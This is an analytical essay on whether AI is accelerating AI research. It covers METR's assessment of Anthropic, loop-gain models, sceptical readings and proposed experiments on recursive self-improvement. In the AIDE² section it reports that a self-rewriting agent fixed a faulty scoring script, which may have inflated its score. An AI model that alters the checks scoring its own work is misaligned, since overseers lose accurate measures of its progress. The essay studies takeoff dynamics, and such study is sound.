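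Cotra guesses on similar grounds that Anthropic's uplift would need to be about 10 by now, and points out that this is close to the 12 that staff report. But the estimate could easily be off by a factor of two, and the self-reports by more.

An uplift of 10 also differs from having ten times as many researchers, who would duplicate some of each other's work and spend time coordinating. Cotra compares the uplift to a bubble in which every researcher experiences ten days for each day that passes outside. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same effect by hiring, no matter how many people it added.

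### High uplift in a weak loop

Loop gain depends on how much uplift rises as AI improves, so knowing the current uplift isn't enough to determine it. Suppose AI makes researchers ten times as productive overnight and never helps them any more than that. If labour's exponent is 0.5, the return to research is 1, and people and chips keep tripling every year, algorithmic progress jumps to 3.2 times its old pace. Researchers would truthfully keep reporting an uplift of 10, even as progress slowed to 1.3 times the old pace after one year and 1.1 times after two.

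A loop can be stronger even when the uplift is much smaller. Suppose AI adds only 20 percent to a laboratory's total research effort at first, but adds 50 percent once algorithms have become 20 percent more efficient. Total research effort has then risen by a quarter. At a return of 1, the loop gain is about 1.2, so the acceleration sustains itself for as long as uplift keeps rising at that rate.

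Measuring how uplift responds to efficiency takes at least two comparable estimates of uplift. Self-reported uplift at Anthropic rose from about 4 in March to about 12 in November. If efficiency was tripling every year, it roughly doubled over those eight months while uplift tripled, so 1 percent more efficiency came with about 1.5 percent more uplift. Greenblatt's exponent for labour, which allows for compute, reduces that to 0.8 percent more research effort. At a return of 1, the loop gain is then about 0.8, or 1.5 without that allowance. But a formal poll and a set of informal remarks are weak evidence of a trend, and the calculation also assumes that only better algorithms raised uplift.

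In its survey, METR at least asked the same people the same question about different dates. The median respondent estimated an uplift of 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026. On the same assumptions, these estimates imply a loop gain of about 0.2. However, most respondents don't work at frontier AI companies, and they gave the earlier figure from memory. That figure also covers a time when METR's trial was finding that AI slowed developers down.

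Uplift can also rise because people use AI more, even if the models stay the same. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily spending on AI use rose from just over $600 to $2,400 in about two months. Some of that growth may reflect better models, but some comes from bigger budgets and new habits, and that part would make the loop look stronger than it is. Increased use will stop adding to uplift once everyone is running as many agents as they can supervise.

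## What did outside evaluators find inside Anthropic?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concludes that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason. Nobody has come closer to testing the loop directly, because METR saw internal records that outsiders normally don't see. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to take some of the findings on trust.

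### Eleven weeks inside the company

A small METR team, equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time employees, spent 12 August to 29 October 2026 at Anthropic. The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to a summary on the news site Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic also shared metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, its own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model, according to a passage of METR's report that Mowshowitz quotes.

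METR chose its own methods and reached its own conclusions, but Anthropic could turn down individual requests for data. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. METR therefore had to rely on the scores Anthropic had recorded for them.

METR is funded by donations and took no payment for the assessment, though Anthropic gave it free use of AI, which METR used mostly for data analysis. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

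Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press report by Chan and Huamani (2026). During the assessment, Dario Amodei was also urging the industry to slow down. Evidence of rapid acceleration could have helped Anthropic with investors and supported Amodei's case, so it matters that METR controlled the conclusions.

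### How much faster?

METR's main public measure is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it allows for error in each model's score, but not for the choice of models or how METR built the scale. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how task difficulty is assumed to be distributed, and METR said that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. The public index has the same weakness, which matters more as models approach the top of the available benchmarks, as Anthropic's increasingly do.

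At 1.1 there would be hardly any acceleration, so the benchmark scores alone don't establish a doubling. METR's overall judgement also draws on evidence that the public can't see. Even with that evidence, the team wasn't unanimous, and METR said a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise it. The judgement covers only well-specified tasks, and models could improve twice as fast at those without doing so at open-ended work.

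The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Adding other companies' models can change the result because the ECI method estimates all benchmark difficulties and model capabilities together. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. One is that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would mean that some of the apparent acceleration comes from a low starting point and the true figure is nearer 1.4.

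The other possibility is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. If other companies train heavily on the kind of question a new benchmark contains, their high scores make the benchmark look easy, and a Claude model that does well without such training gets too little credit. The figure of 1.4 would then be too low. A pace of 1.4 gives Anthropic about five extra months of progress a year, while the other estimate, 1.9, gives it about eleven.

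### What the unreleased models added

Someone who saw only the released models could argue that Anthropic's pace hadn't changed. In spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the old trend, by Anthropic's estimate. The trend had been rising by 13.6 points a year, so this was a lead of about five months. But Claude Opus 4.7, released afterwards, was only 1 point above the same trend. Mythos Preview may have been an unusually big model that raised Anthropic's scores once without changing the underlying pace.

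Scores from later models can test this. As a simplified example, suppose the old pace was 15 points a year and any jump added 6 points six months after October 2025.

| What happened after October 2025 | Points gained after 6 months | After 9 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 7.5 | 11.3 | 15 |
| A jump, then the old pace | 13.5 | 17.3 | 21 |
| A jump, then 1.63 times the old pace | 13.5 | 19.6 | 25.7 |
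| 1.9 times the old pace throughout | 14.3 | 21.4 | 28.5 |

After six months, a single jump and a pace that has nearly doubled would produce scores less than a point apart, too close to tell which had happened. After a year, the scores would differ by 7.5 points.

METR placed Anthropic's unreleased models on the same timeline as released models, dating each from when it became available to most Anthropic employees. Including them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, a figure Anthropic had published with one of its Haiku models, to about 1.9. Mowshowitz thinks a single jump was a valid reading of the public scores, but says the internal scores rule it out.

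They don't rule out a jump combined with a smaller change of pace. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong contributor had Claude redraw METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by 1.63 times the old slope also fit the data well. In the example above, that is less than 3 points behind the steady 1.9 after a full year. Epoch AI's public index has a margin of error of about ±3 points for a single recent model.

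If there was a jump, it may have come from a bigger training run. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, but dprkay wonders whether that conclusion applies to the jump or only to the change of slope. The smaller Opus models have also been improving very quickly, and dprkay suggests that Anthropic may be training them partly on the output of Mythos models. If so, the smaller models would be catching up, and that effect would have to end once they are close behind.

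dprkay's best guess is that Anthropic was moving at about 1.5 times its old pace for much of 2026 and reached 2 only recently. Another possibility on dprkay's list is that the whole pattern is noise that happens to match what people already expected.

### What METR thinks caused it

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 percent, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. If the pace is now 1.9 times what it was, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share.

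The interviews support more than one explanation. One researcher told METR that an idea used to take a day or two to build, so people left some experiments untried, and that they now test many more with AI's help. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. dprkay noticed that a third favoured a non-AI factor, which Anthropic redacted. Hiring explains an acceleration only if hiring itself sped up, because frontier companies were already adding staff quickly during the earlier period.

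The self-reported uplift figure of 12 is weaker evidence than the interviews. It came from informal Slack polls in which staff used emoji reactions to vote on how much the best internal model sped up their own work. METR treated it as very loose evidence.

METR thinks that factors other than AI probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025. This is hard to reconcile with a single straight line since October 2025. If AI caused much less of the acceleration at the start than it does now, a straight line requires the other causes to have faded at about the rate that AI's contribution grew. That could happen if, say, the boost from a new training method wore off just as coding agents improved, but it is the same sort of coincidence that would keep progress steady while feedback strengthens. dprkay's version, in which the pace rises from 1.5 to 2, doesn't require this coincidence,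 because AI's contribution could have added to the earlier causes.

METR also saw no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. This may be the most important finding for the loop, because many sceptics expect progress to hit a bottleneck soon. For example, O'Shei (2026) argues in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* that researchers who write code faster still need computing time, power and clean data to find out whether their ideas work. Unlike O'Shei, METR had access to internal data on the question, but Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks, so readers can't tell whether METR found that experiments had plenty of compute or expected Anthropic to buy more.

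### What readers can't check

METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The evidence it couldn't discuss includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

Readers can therefore redraw the lines through the AECI scores and argue about the fit, as dprkay did, but they can't check the 80 percent figure because the reasons for it are missing. Nor can they work out what happened in late 2025, since at least one candidate cause is redacted. METR also gave no separate figures for different stages of training. It might matter a good deal whether AI was mostly speeding up pretraining or reinforcement learning, because companies can change reinforcement learning much more quickly.

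The estimates of algorithmic progress are probably the most serious loss. Loop gain concerns growth in algorithmic efficiency, and published estimates of that growth range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. Anthropic presumably knows its own figure much more precisely. If outsiders had that figure for each of the last three years, along with the company's research staff and compute, they could estimate how much of the change has to be attributed to AI.

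Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

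Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the redacted case for acceleration is stronger than the published one. He may be right, since METR relied heavily on the redacted evidence and still settled on a doubling. But METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Publishing all the evidence would let more people debate the answer, but might not settle the question.

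### Was Anthropic just catching up with OpenAI?

The best sceptical argument comes from the pseudonymous LessWrong contributor nostalgebraist, in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). The public ECI began rising faster in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Looking at each company separately, nostalgebraist finds that this speed-up came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no such speed-up until late 2025. It was about the same size as OpenAI's and is visible in the public ECI without any internal data.

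Each company appears to have sped up once, by a factor of about 2. People attributed OpenAI's acceleration to large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, and nobody credited coding agents, which weren't good enough yet. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's acceleration, which came a year later, shouldn't be explained the same way.

This would also explain how Anthropic could double its pace while the best public ECI score kept rising at a steady rate. A company that starts behind the leader can go much faster without affecting the best score until it takes the lead.

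METR's confidence about training compute doesn't rule this out, because a company can move a larger share of its compute into reinforcement learning while its total grows at the usual rate. The fact that Anthropic's faster pace has lasted a year doesn't rule it out either, since OpenAI's progress also stayed roughly linear after its own bend.

METR's judgement about October 2026 does count against nostalgebraist's explanation. METR allows for a large non-AI cause at the beginning but thinks AI has since become the main cause, so the two disagree mostly about what kept the pace high after the beginning. METR had seen Anthropic's metrics on reinforcement learning and the training compute in each domain, so it was well placed to notice a delayed version of OpenAI's surge. But the evidence that persuaded METR isn't public, and nostalgebraist's explanation deserves a lot of weight from anyone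 working only from released scores.

### Who gets credit for the extra chips?

A different objection comes from Tadepalli (2026), who accepts that AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive but argues, in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, that the company would then have had a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. If it did, AI's own share of the acceleration falls below half. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but training compute is separate from the compute used to test ideas.

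The argument uses Greenblatt's model, with exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for experimental compute. If AI makes researchers four times as productive, they can test many more ideas, so each additional chip is worth more. If chips cost the same however many the company uses, its best response in this model is to quadruple experimental compute too. The extra labour then makes progress about 2.1 times as fast and the extra compute about 1.9 times, for a combined factor of 4. On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55 percent of the speedup and compute for 45 percent.

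If that split is applied to METR's 80 percent, AI's direct help accounts for 44 percent of the acceleration and compute for 36 percent. The remaining 20 percent is still due to whatever other causes METR had in mind.

Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives. If chips were unavailable, or had to be taken from training runs and paying customers, the company would have added fewer. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, lists this as a weakness that Tadepalli concedes. For labour to get 80 percent of the credit it shares with compute, the cost of additional compute would have to rise about 2.5-fold with each doubling. In the example, Anthropic would then have increased experimental compute by only about half, instead of quadrupling it as cheap chips would have justified.

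Anthropic might also have been slow to reallocate compute. Tadepalli doubts this, because frontier companies constantly think about how to allocate it. That seems reasonable, but it is an argument about incentives. A record of Anthropic's experimental compute before and after October 2025 would be far better evidence than either side has. Compute could explain an acceleration only if the record showed that compute grew faster than before.

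METR and Tadepalli may not disagree. If Anthropic bought or reassigned chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, then without AI it would have had neither the extra productivity nor the extra chips, and 80 percent could be a fair estimate of the difference AI made.

An acceleration that needs more chips doesn't sustain itself, though, so the extra chips shouldn't count toward loop gain. The 44 percent is therefore closer to the relevant figure, provided that Tadepalli is right about how much compute Anthropic added.

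It also matters where the chips came from. A company that uses a quarter of its chips for experiments can at most quadruple that share, and only by shutting down everything else it does. The process can go on for longer if better models bring in revenue to buy new chips, which is the wider economic loop that Davidson and colleagues modelled. But the speed of that loop is limited by how fast manufacturers can make chips and companies can build data centres.

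Tadepalli concludes that rules limiting research compute would work better than METR's 80 percent figure suggests. In the example, a company that couldn't add experimental compute would speed up 2.1-fold instead of fourfold.

### How people read the report

Cotra, who didn't work on METR's assessment or see the redacted evidence, calls the assessment the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. In her reading, Anthropic has already crossed its own formal threshold for dramatic acceleration. METR writes in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed it. Cotra's larger worry is that the acceleration will compound.

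Mowshowitz found the result unsurprising and was more struck that so many people, including METR's own team, hadn't expected it. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed progress up by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times with Claude Opus 5.5. The surprise of well-informed sceptics is itself some evidence, because METR's team evidently wasn't looking for a doubling.

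Some accounts of METR's report make stronger claims than METR did. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, writes that METR attributes almost all of the acceleration to AI. METR guessed about 80 percent, and only for the current acceleration. Linch also takes the report as strong evidence that AI research is more like mathematics, a well-defined field, than like running a business. This could be true, but METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, where an AI that is good at mathematics would be expected to improve fastest.

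O'Shei accepts that AI tools are bringing Anthropic practical gains but objects to treating a doubled index as runaway self-improvement. This limited objection is correct, because a doubling could come from a loop that will soon level off or from one that will keep accelerating.

### Which worlds survive

Progress was steady in all three illustrative worlds, whether feedback was absent, moderate or strong. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, none of them fits exactly, and either feedback has recently grown faster than difficulty or outside inputs have sped up. We can still ask how strong the feedback would have to be to produce METR's numbers.

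Suppose outside inputs alone would produce one unit of algorithmic progress. With a loop gain of 0.5, that progress leads to another half unit, which leads to another quarter, and so on, for a total of two. Once the pace has settled, a loop gain of G multiplies the speed of algorithmic progress by:

1 / (1 − G)

In the moderate world, feedback has a gain of 0.39, so algorithms improve about 1.6 times as fast as they would without it. In the strong world, the gain is 0.75 and they improve four times as fast. Overall progress also depends on training compute. If compute used to contribute as much as algorithms, and its growth hasn't changed, overall progress becomes about 1.3 times as fast with moderate feedback and 2.5 times as fast with strong feedback. Both figures fall within the range METR said wouldn't surprise it.

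The same calculation can run backwards, from the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it to the loop gain:

| Overall pace compared with before | Loop gain if AI's share is 44% | Loop gain if AI's share is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| 1.9 times | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| 3 times | 0.64 | 0.76 |

METR's central figures give a gain of about 0.6, close to what Cunningham and colleagues' numbers imply. Tadepalli's split lowers the gain to 0.44. These figures are rough, and the choice between 1.4 and 3 matters more than the dispute over chips.

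It is now very hard to argue that there is no feedback. AI would have to add nothing to research at a company where people say they try far more ideas because of it, and where an outside team with unusual access thinks AI causes most of the acceleration. A sceptic could still cite the estimate of 1.1 and attribute the rest to reinforcement learning. But even nostalgebraist's argument, which is about what caused the bend, leaves room for AI to have helped somewhat.

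METR's report doesn't show whether feedback is moderate or strong. It also doesn't rule out a gain above 1, because the formula applies only once the pace has settled, and Anthropic's may not have. A loop that kept accelerating would double the pace at some point. A large one-off rise in uplift could also double it for a while, even if better models added little more after that. One year of noisy scores is not enough to tell these cases apart.

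The report rules out only one form of closure for October 2026, full automation. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life" and thought such contributions could come soon.

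## Which observations would tell the two cases apart?

METR's assessment left open whether feedback at Anthropic is moderate or strong, and more scores may not settle the question. An experiment can distinguish a weak loop from a strong one held back by rising difficulty if it changes only one thing. For example, experimenters could take AI away from some researchers, or give an old model and a new one the same problem.

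| Test | If the loop is weak | If the loop is strong but difficulty is rising fast | Can outsiders run it or see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take AI away from researchers | Research slows a little | Research slows sharply and at once | Not inside a frontier company |
| Add labour without adding chips | Probably adds little research | Adds a lot | Yes, on small models |
| Give old and new models the same problem | They do about equally well | The new model does much better | Yes, with released models |
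| Have an improved system make further improvements | It is hardly better at this than its predecessor | It is much better from the same starting point | Yes, for the software around a model |
| Compare laboratories with different AI | They progress at similar speeds, other things equal | The one with better AI pulls ahead | Partly, since chips and internal models are mostly secret |

### Taking AI away

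The most direct test is to take AI away from researchers and measure how much their progress slows. In the three illustrative worlds, progress looks identical for three years, but by then AI multiplies research effort by 1, 8 or nearly 20,000. If a company removed AI at that point, research would continue at the same rate in the first world, fall to an eighth of its previous rate in the second and almost stop in the third. Rising difficulty can't hide the drop, because research is no harder the day after the removal than the day before.

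Removing all AI reveals only total uplift, though, and a laboratory can have high uplift but a weak loop. A company would learn more by giving some teams this year's model and others last year's. Suppose efficiency tripled between the two models, and teams with the newer one did twice as much research. Then φ, the elasticity of research effort to efficiency, is ln 2 / ln 3, or 0.63. The progress curve gives β/λ − φ, which is 1 in this example, so β/λ is 1.63 and the loop gain is 0.39. If teams with the newer model did 27 times as much research, φ would be 3 and the gain would be 0.75 for the same curve.

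The trial might not slow the company's research very much. With an uplift of 4 and an exponent of 0.5 for labour, teams without AI would work at half speed. Taking AI away from a tenth of the research staff for three months would then reduce the company's research over that period by about 5 percent.

Suddenly withdrawing AI would overstate its contribution until researchers had adjusted, which could take months. After relying on agents for a year, they may have code that nobody has read closely and projects that only make sense with agents. Similarly, a power cut stops a modern factory, but if electricity had never existed, the owners would have built the factory around some other source of power. But teams without AI could still use tools and results that their colleagues had produced with it, so they would lose less than a whole company that lost AI.

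Outsiders can run this kind of trial on volunteers, as METR did with open-source developers. At a frontier company, management would have to agree to it.

### Anthropic's 14-day wait

Anthropic has agreed to withhold AI from its researchers in a very limited way. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law that would make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly better model to improve future ones. Until such a law exists, Anthropic will wait 14 days "as an experiment" after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable.

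Critics have mostly asked how much delay this would cause. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates a total of at most 84 days over six generations of models. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives forecasts from the AI Futures Project, a group that models AI takeoff. If the wait continued throughout takeoff, it would delay full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

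Amodei presents the wait as a safety measure, so what it could show about the loop has to be inferred. Anthropic's researchers will keep using older models during the 14 days, so any slowdown would show only what the newest model adds. Suppose uplift is 4 with the newest model and 3 with the one before, and labour's exponent is again 0.5. Research would run 13 percent slower during the wait and lose just under two days of progress. Without any AI, it would lose seven days, so the two-day loss would leave out most of AI's contribution.

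The newest model's contribution still matters for estimating loop gain, but two weeks is too short to measure it well. Researchers need time to learn what a new model is good for, and they can hold jobs for it until the wait ends. The end of a big training run may also free chips for experiments, which would speed up research while the wait was slowing it down.

The effect would be invisible from outside. The best ECI score has been rising by about 14 points a year, so even if all research stopped for two weeks, the loss would be about half a point. That is well within the margin of error for a single recent model, which is about 3 points either way.

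A 90-day wait would give a company much better internal data, but it still wouldn't produce a visible dip, because a 13 percent slowdown would again mean a loss of about half a point. A regulator could learn something from the wait by setting different lengths for different companies, since a rule that affects them all equally leaves no comparison group.

### Changing labour and compute separately

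AI supplies research labour, so the loop can be strong on a fixed stock of chips only if extra labour helps a lot without extra compute. Estimates of this based on AI companies' past spending contradict each other. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who have both worked on such estimates, think researchers have learned most of what they can from existing data and should run experiments. They suggest giving different researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much each researcher improves the software.

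A company could vary labour in the same way, by giving some teams four times as much, from people or AI agents, with no extra chips. If labour and compute carry equal weight, research effort would rise 2.3-fold at an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, Whitfill and Wu's basic estimate. It would rise 2-fold at an elasticity of 1 and 1.6-fold at 0.5. At zero, close to their other estimate, it wouldn't rise at all. An experiment of reasonable size should easily distinguish results this far apart. All the teams would be working on equally hard problems, so rising difficulty couldn't affect the comparison.

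If extra labour added almost nothing, a strong loop on fixed chips would be very unlikely, however capable the AI. A large effect would be less decisive, because it would show that labour is valuable but not that each new model supplies much more of it.

Ho and Whitfill also want to know how well methods that work in small training runs carry over to large ones, which affects how much of a bottleneck compute is. A third experiment would measure how much software progress really comes from better training data. If most of it did, they would think an explosion less likely. That seems right if people write or collect the data, but less so if AI models generate it.

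Outsiders can run these experiments on small models, but Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that checking a result at the frontier takes as much compute as a frontier training run. Small experiments might also give a misleading answer. One prolific contributor to the nanoGPT speedrun told METR that the bottleneck was ideas, not compute, and this contributor and another had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips for all their records. At a frontier company, the bottleneck might be compute instead.

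One reader of the proposal doubted that it would add much to existing machine-learning research. They would rather study what stops AI from automating research, such as its weakness at learning on the job, and how quickly those obstacles are shrinking. That would help predict full automation, but it wouldn't measure how strong the feedback is once AI does the research.

### The same problem for every model

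In ordinary research, the newest model always works on the newest problems, so models improve at the same time as the problems get harder. An experimenter can separate the two changes by keeping old models and old code.

Suppose a team with a fixed number of people and chips tries to improve some training code. It uses either last year's model or this year's, and it starts from either last year's code or this year's. Efficiency has tripled in the meantime, and λ is 1. The table shows how fast the team would progress in each of the three worlds, where 1 is its speed with last year's model on last year's code.

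| | No feedback | Moderate feedback | Strong feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| This year's model on last year's code | 1 | 2 | 27 |
| Last year's model on this year's code | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/81 |
| This year's model on this year's code | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The bottom row, ordinary progress, looks the same in every case, so observing it isn't enough to tell the cases apart. The top row isolates the effect of feedback, and the middle row isolates the effect of difficulty.

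METR has tried something like the top row with AI agents working alone on the nanoGPT speedrun. Agents tend to do better than people on a small budget and worse on a large one, so METR looks for the amount of money at which the two would achieve the same improvement, which it calls the agent's expenditure horizon.

For the human side of the comparison, METR interviewed two of the top contributors and had an AI model estimate the work behind each record. METR settled on about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each 1 percent cut in training time. It then gave six AI models the same code from March 2026 and let each spend up to $10,000 on AI use and chips over five days.

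The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from 2025, were noise and disappeared when METR reran the code. GPT-5.5 made training about 1 percent faster, which gave it an expenditure horizon of $2,300. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5 percent faster, for a horizon of $3,300.

Newer models do better on the same problem, as they should if there is any feedback. But the gains are small beside the 57 percent cut in training time that contributors achieved between January 2025 and April 2026. The contest's maintainer would have accepted only 50 to 60 percent of the agents' speed-up and described their changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". The dollar figures also depend heavily on what a 1 percent cut is assumed to cost people. At $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120, and at $10,000 it rises to $14,400.

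The agents in METR's test also worked alone. Most frontier research is done by people working with agents, and together they might do much better than either would separately. The test is therefore better evidence of how close AI is to full automation than of how much it is already speeding up research.

### Picking the apples within reach

An agent may beat a person on a budget of $1,000, but running it ten times need not give ten times the gain. METR explains this with what it calls an apple-picking model. Possible improvements are like apples on a tree, and an agent can reach only some of them. It picks those quickly and cheaply, then has nothing left to pick. A person is slower but can reach more of the tree.

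The model predicts that an agent will do worse, relative to people, on code that other agents have already improved. Past work by people shouldn't have this effect, presumably because people make improvements of all kinds and leave the mix of remaining ones much the same. The March 2026 code already included some improvements by AI, so METR may have underestimated what its agents could do on code that AI hadn't already improved.

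If AI research in general works like this, a company can't make up for a limited model by running more copies of it. The strength of the loop would depend on how many new kinds of improvement each new model can find. Progress might come in spurts, with easy gains after each new model and a lull once they ran out.

A model would have no expenditure horizon if people could never overtake it, however large the budget. METR notes that if this were true across frontier research, it would count as automated AI research by many definitions. Outsiders could observe this on any single problem.

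### Is the speedrun getting harder?

METR's figures for human effort also give a rough version of the table's middle row. From January 2025, contributors cut the training time from about 3 minutes to 1.5, yet each further 1 percent reduction seemed to take about as much work as before. In the three worlds, doubling efficiency makes the next gain take 2, 3 or 16 times as much work. The speedrun therefore does not support the idea that fast-rising difficulty is hiding strong feedback.

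It isn't strong evidence against the idea either. METR calls its finding very weak and doubts that costs would stay flat over a wider range. In the contest's first months, 1 percent cost only about $200, mostly because contributors were borrowing techniques that others had already invented. Once those ran out, the cost rose more than tenfold.

The estimates also count only human hours. If contributors were getting more and more help from AI, the work behind each gain could have grown a lot while the hours stayed the same. To rule this out, someone would have to have people work on both the old and new code without AI.

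An outside organisation can run all of these comparisons on released models, but it has to check that the models weren't trained on the answers. When METR started some runs from an older record, it found that the models' training data included later solutions. Companies may also have trained their models on the speedrun itself, which would make the models look better at research than they are.

### Is the successor a better improver?

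A system can get better at its job without getting better at improving itself. In *From Grind to Grasp*, Sunehag (2026) of Google DeepMind draws this distinction with a quantity called recursive gain. When a system helps build its successor, the gain is positive if the successor needs less work for a comparable improvement or gets a bigger improvement from the same resources. Sunehag counts a process as recursive self-improvement only if such gains continue along a sequence of successors.

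Fast progress doesn't satisfy this definition by itself. If more people and machines work in parallel, progress can speed up even though each improvement takes more total work. Human effort per improvement can also fall while machine computation per improvement rises. That would feel like a runaway loop to people inside a company, but the company might just be speeding up by using more computation.

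A lot depends on what counts as "comparable". If the old system and its successor start from the same code and the successor improves it with less work, there is some feedback, which is true of both moderate and strong loops. A much harder test requires each successor to make the *next* improvement, starting from code its predecessors have already improved, with less work than the last one took. To pass, feedback has to reduce the work faster than rising difficulty adds to it, which roughly means a loop gain above 1. A laboratory with strong feedback but even faster-rising difficulty would pass the first test easily and fail the second.

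The closest published attempt at such a test is AIDE², a system from the company Weco AI. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes two AI agents, one of which rewrites the other. The inner agent works on research tasks such as training a model to hit a target. The outer agent edits the inner agent's code, tests the new version on a set of tasks with a fixed budget, and keeps it if it beats the best score so far on hidden data. The underlying language models stay the same throughout, and only the software around the inner model changes, including how the agent searches for solutions and what it remembers.

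AIDE² ran for eight days without human help and tried 99 rewrites. It kept seven, which raised the score from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. The final version also matched or beat the engineers' agent on four benchmarks that were not used in the selection, including one on weather forecasting. The improvement is therefore probably real, though at least one change repaired a faulty scoring script, which may have raised the score a little without making the agent better at research.

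AIDE²'s improvements didn't come any faster as the run went on. It kept its 2nd, 6th, 28th, 39th, 47th, 63rd and 85th attempts, so the first two successes took six attempts and the last two took 38. That is what we'd expect from a fixed researcher running out of easy ideas, and the outer agent was in fact the same human-built one throughout. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a review of self-improving systems, makes the same point, that a series of better research agents doesn't show that whatever produces them is getting better.

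Some of the gains also look hard to repeat. The final version cut its typical prompt length by a factor of 7 to about 50, depending on the benchmark, which left more of the budget for trying solutions. No later version could save that much again.

Srikanth and colleagues tested whether an improved agent makes a better improver, in what they call the "ignition test". They put the version from attempt 47 in charge of rewriting and compared it with the human-built agent in the same role. Each had three runs of 50 attempts from the same starting point. The average final scores were 0.780 for the improved agent and 0.782 for the human-built one. The improved agent got close to its final score after about 20 attempts and the human-built one after about 40, which might be a sign of faster improvement. With three runs each, they consider the result inconclusive and say a proper answer would be too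 expensive.

A clear win would still have covered only one step of the sequence that Sunehag asks for. A better test would put the original agent, the version from attempt 47 and the final version in the outer role in turn, with many runs of each. If each did better than the last by a growing margin, that would be evidence of a strong loop in this kind of software. Outsiders can run this test if they can pay for it, but not on a whole frontier model, since each step would require a new training run.

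### Comparing laboratories

Laboratories differ in how good their AI is and how many chips they have, but simply ranking them shows very little, because the company with the best AI often also has the best researchers and a great deal of compute.

Changes in pace over time are more useful. Suppose one laboratory starts using a much better internal model and its pace rises from 10 points a year to 16, while a similar laboratory without such a model goes from 10 to 12. Two points of the rise may come from something both laboratories had, such as a new training method, which leaves four that the better model could explain. Outsiders can estimate each laboratory's pace from its released models, but they would also need to know when the first laboratory began using its internal model and whether it added chips at the same time.

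Ideas also leak between companies, through published papers, staff who change jobs and released products that rivals can study. Suppose AI doubles laboratory A's discoveries from one unit a year to two, while laboratory B makes one without AI. If half of each laboratory's discoveries reach the other, A gets 2.5 units a year and B gets 2, so A progresses only 25 percent faster than B even though AI has doubled A's own output.

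With enough leakage, even a very strong loop could leave almost no gap. This happens in Burtsev's example, where two laboratories can sustain an acceleration together but not alone. Comparing them would miss the feedback they share, because it speeds both up.

Leaks would bias even a large natural experiment. If American law imposed a 90-day wait, researchers could compare American companies with Chinese ones. But if the Chinese companies depend partly on American ideas, the wait would slow them too, and the difference between the two countries would understate what AI had been contributing.

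## What would companies have to disclose?

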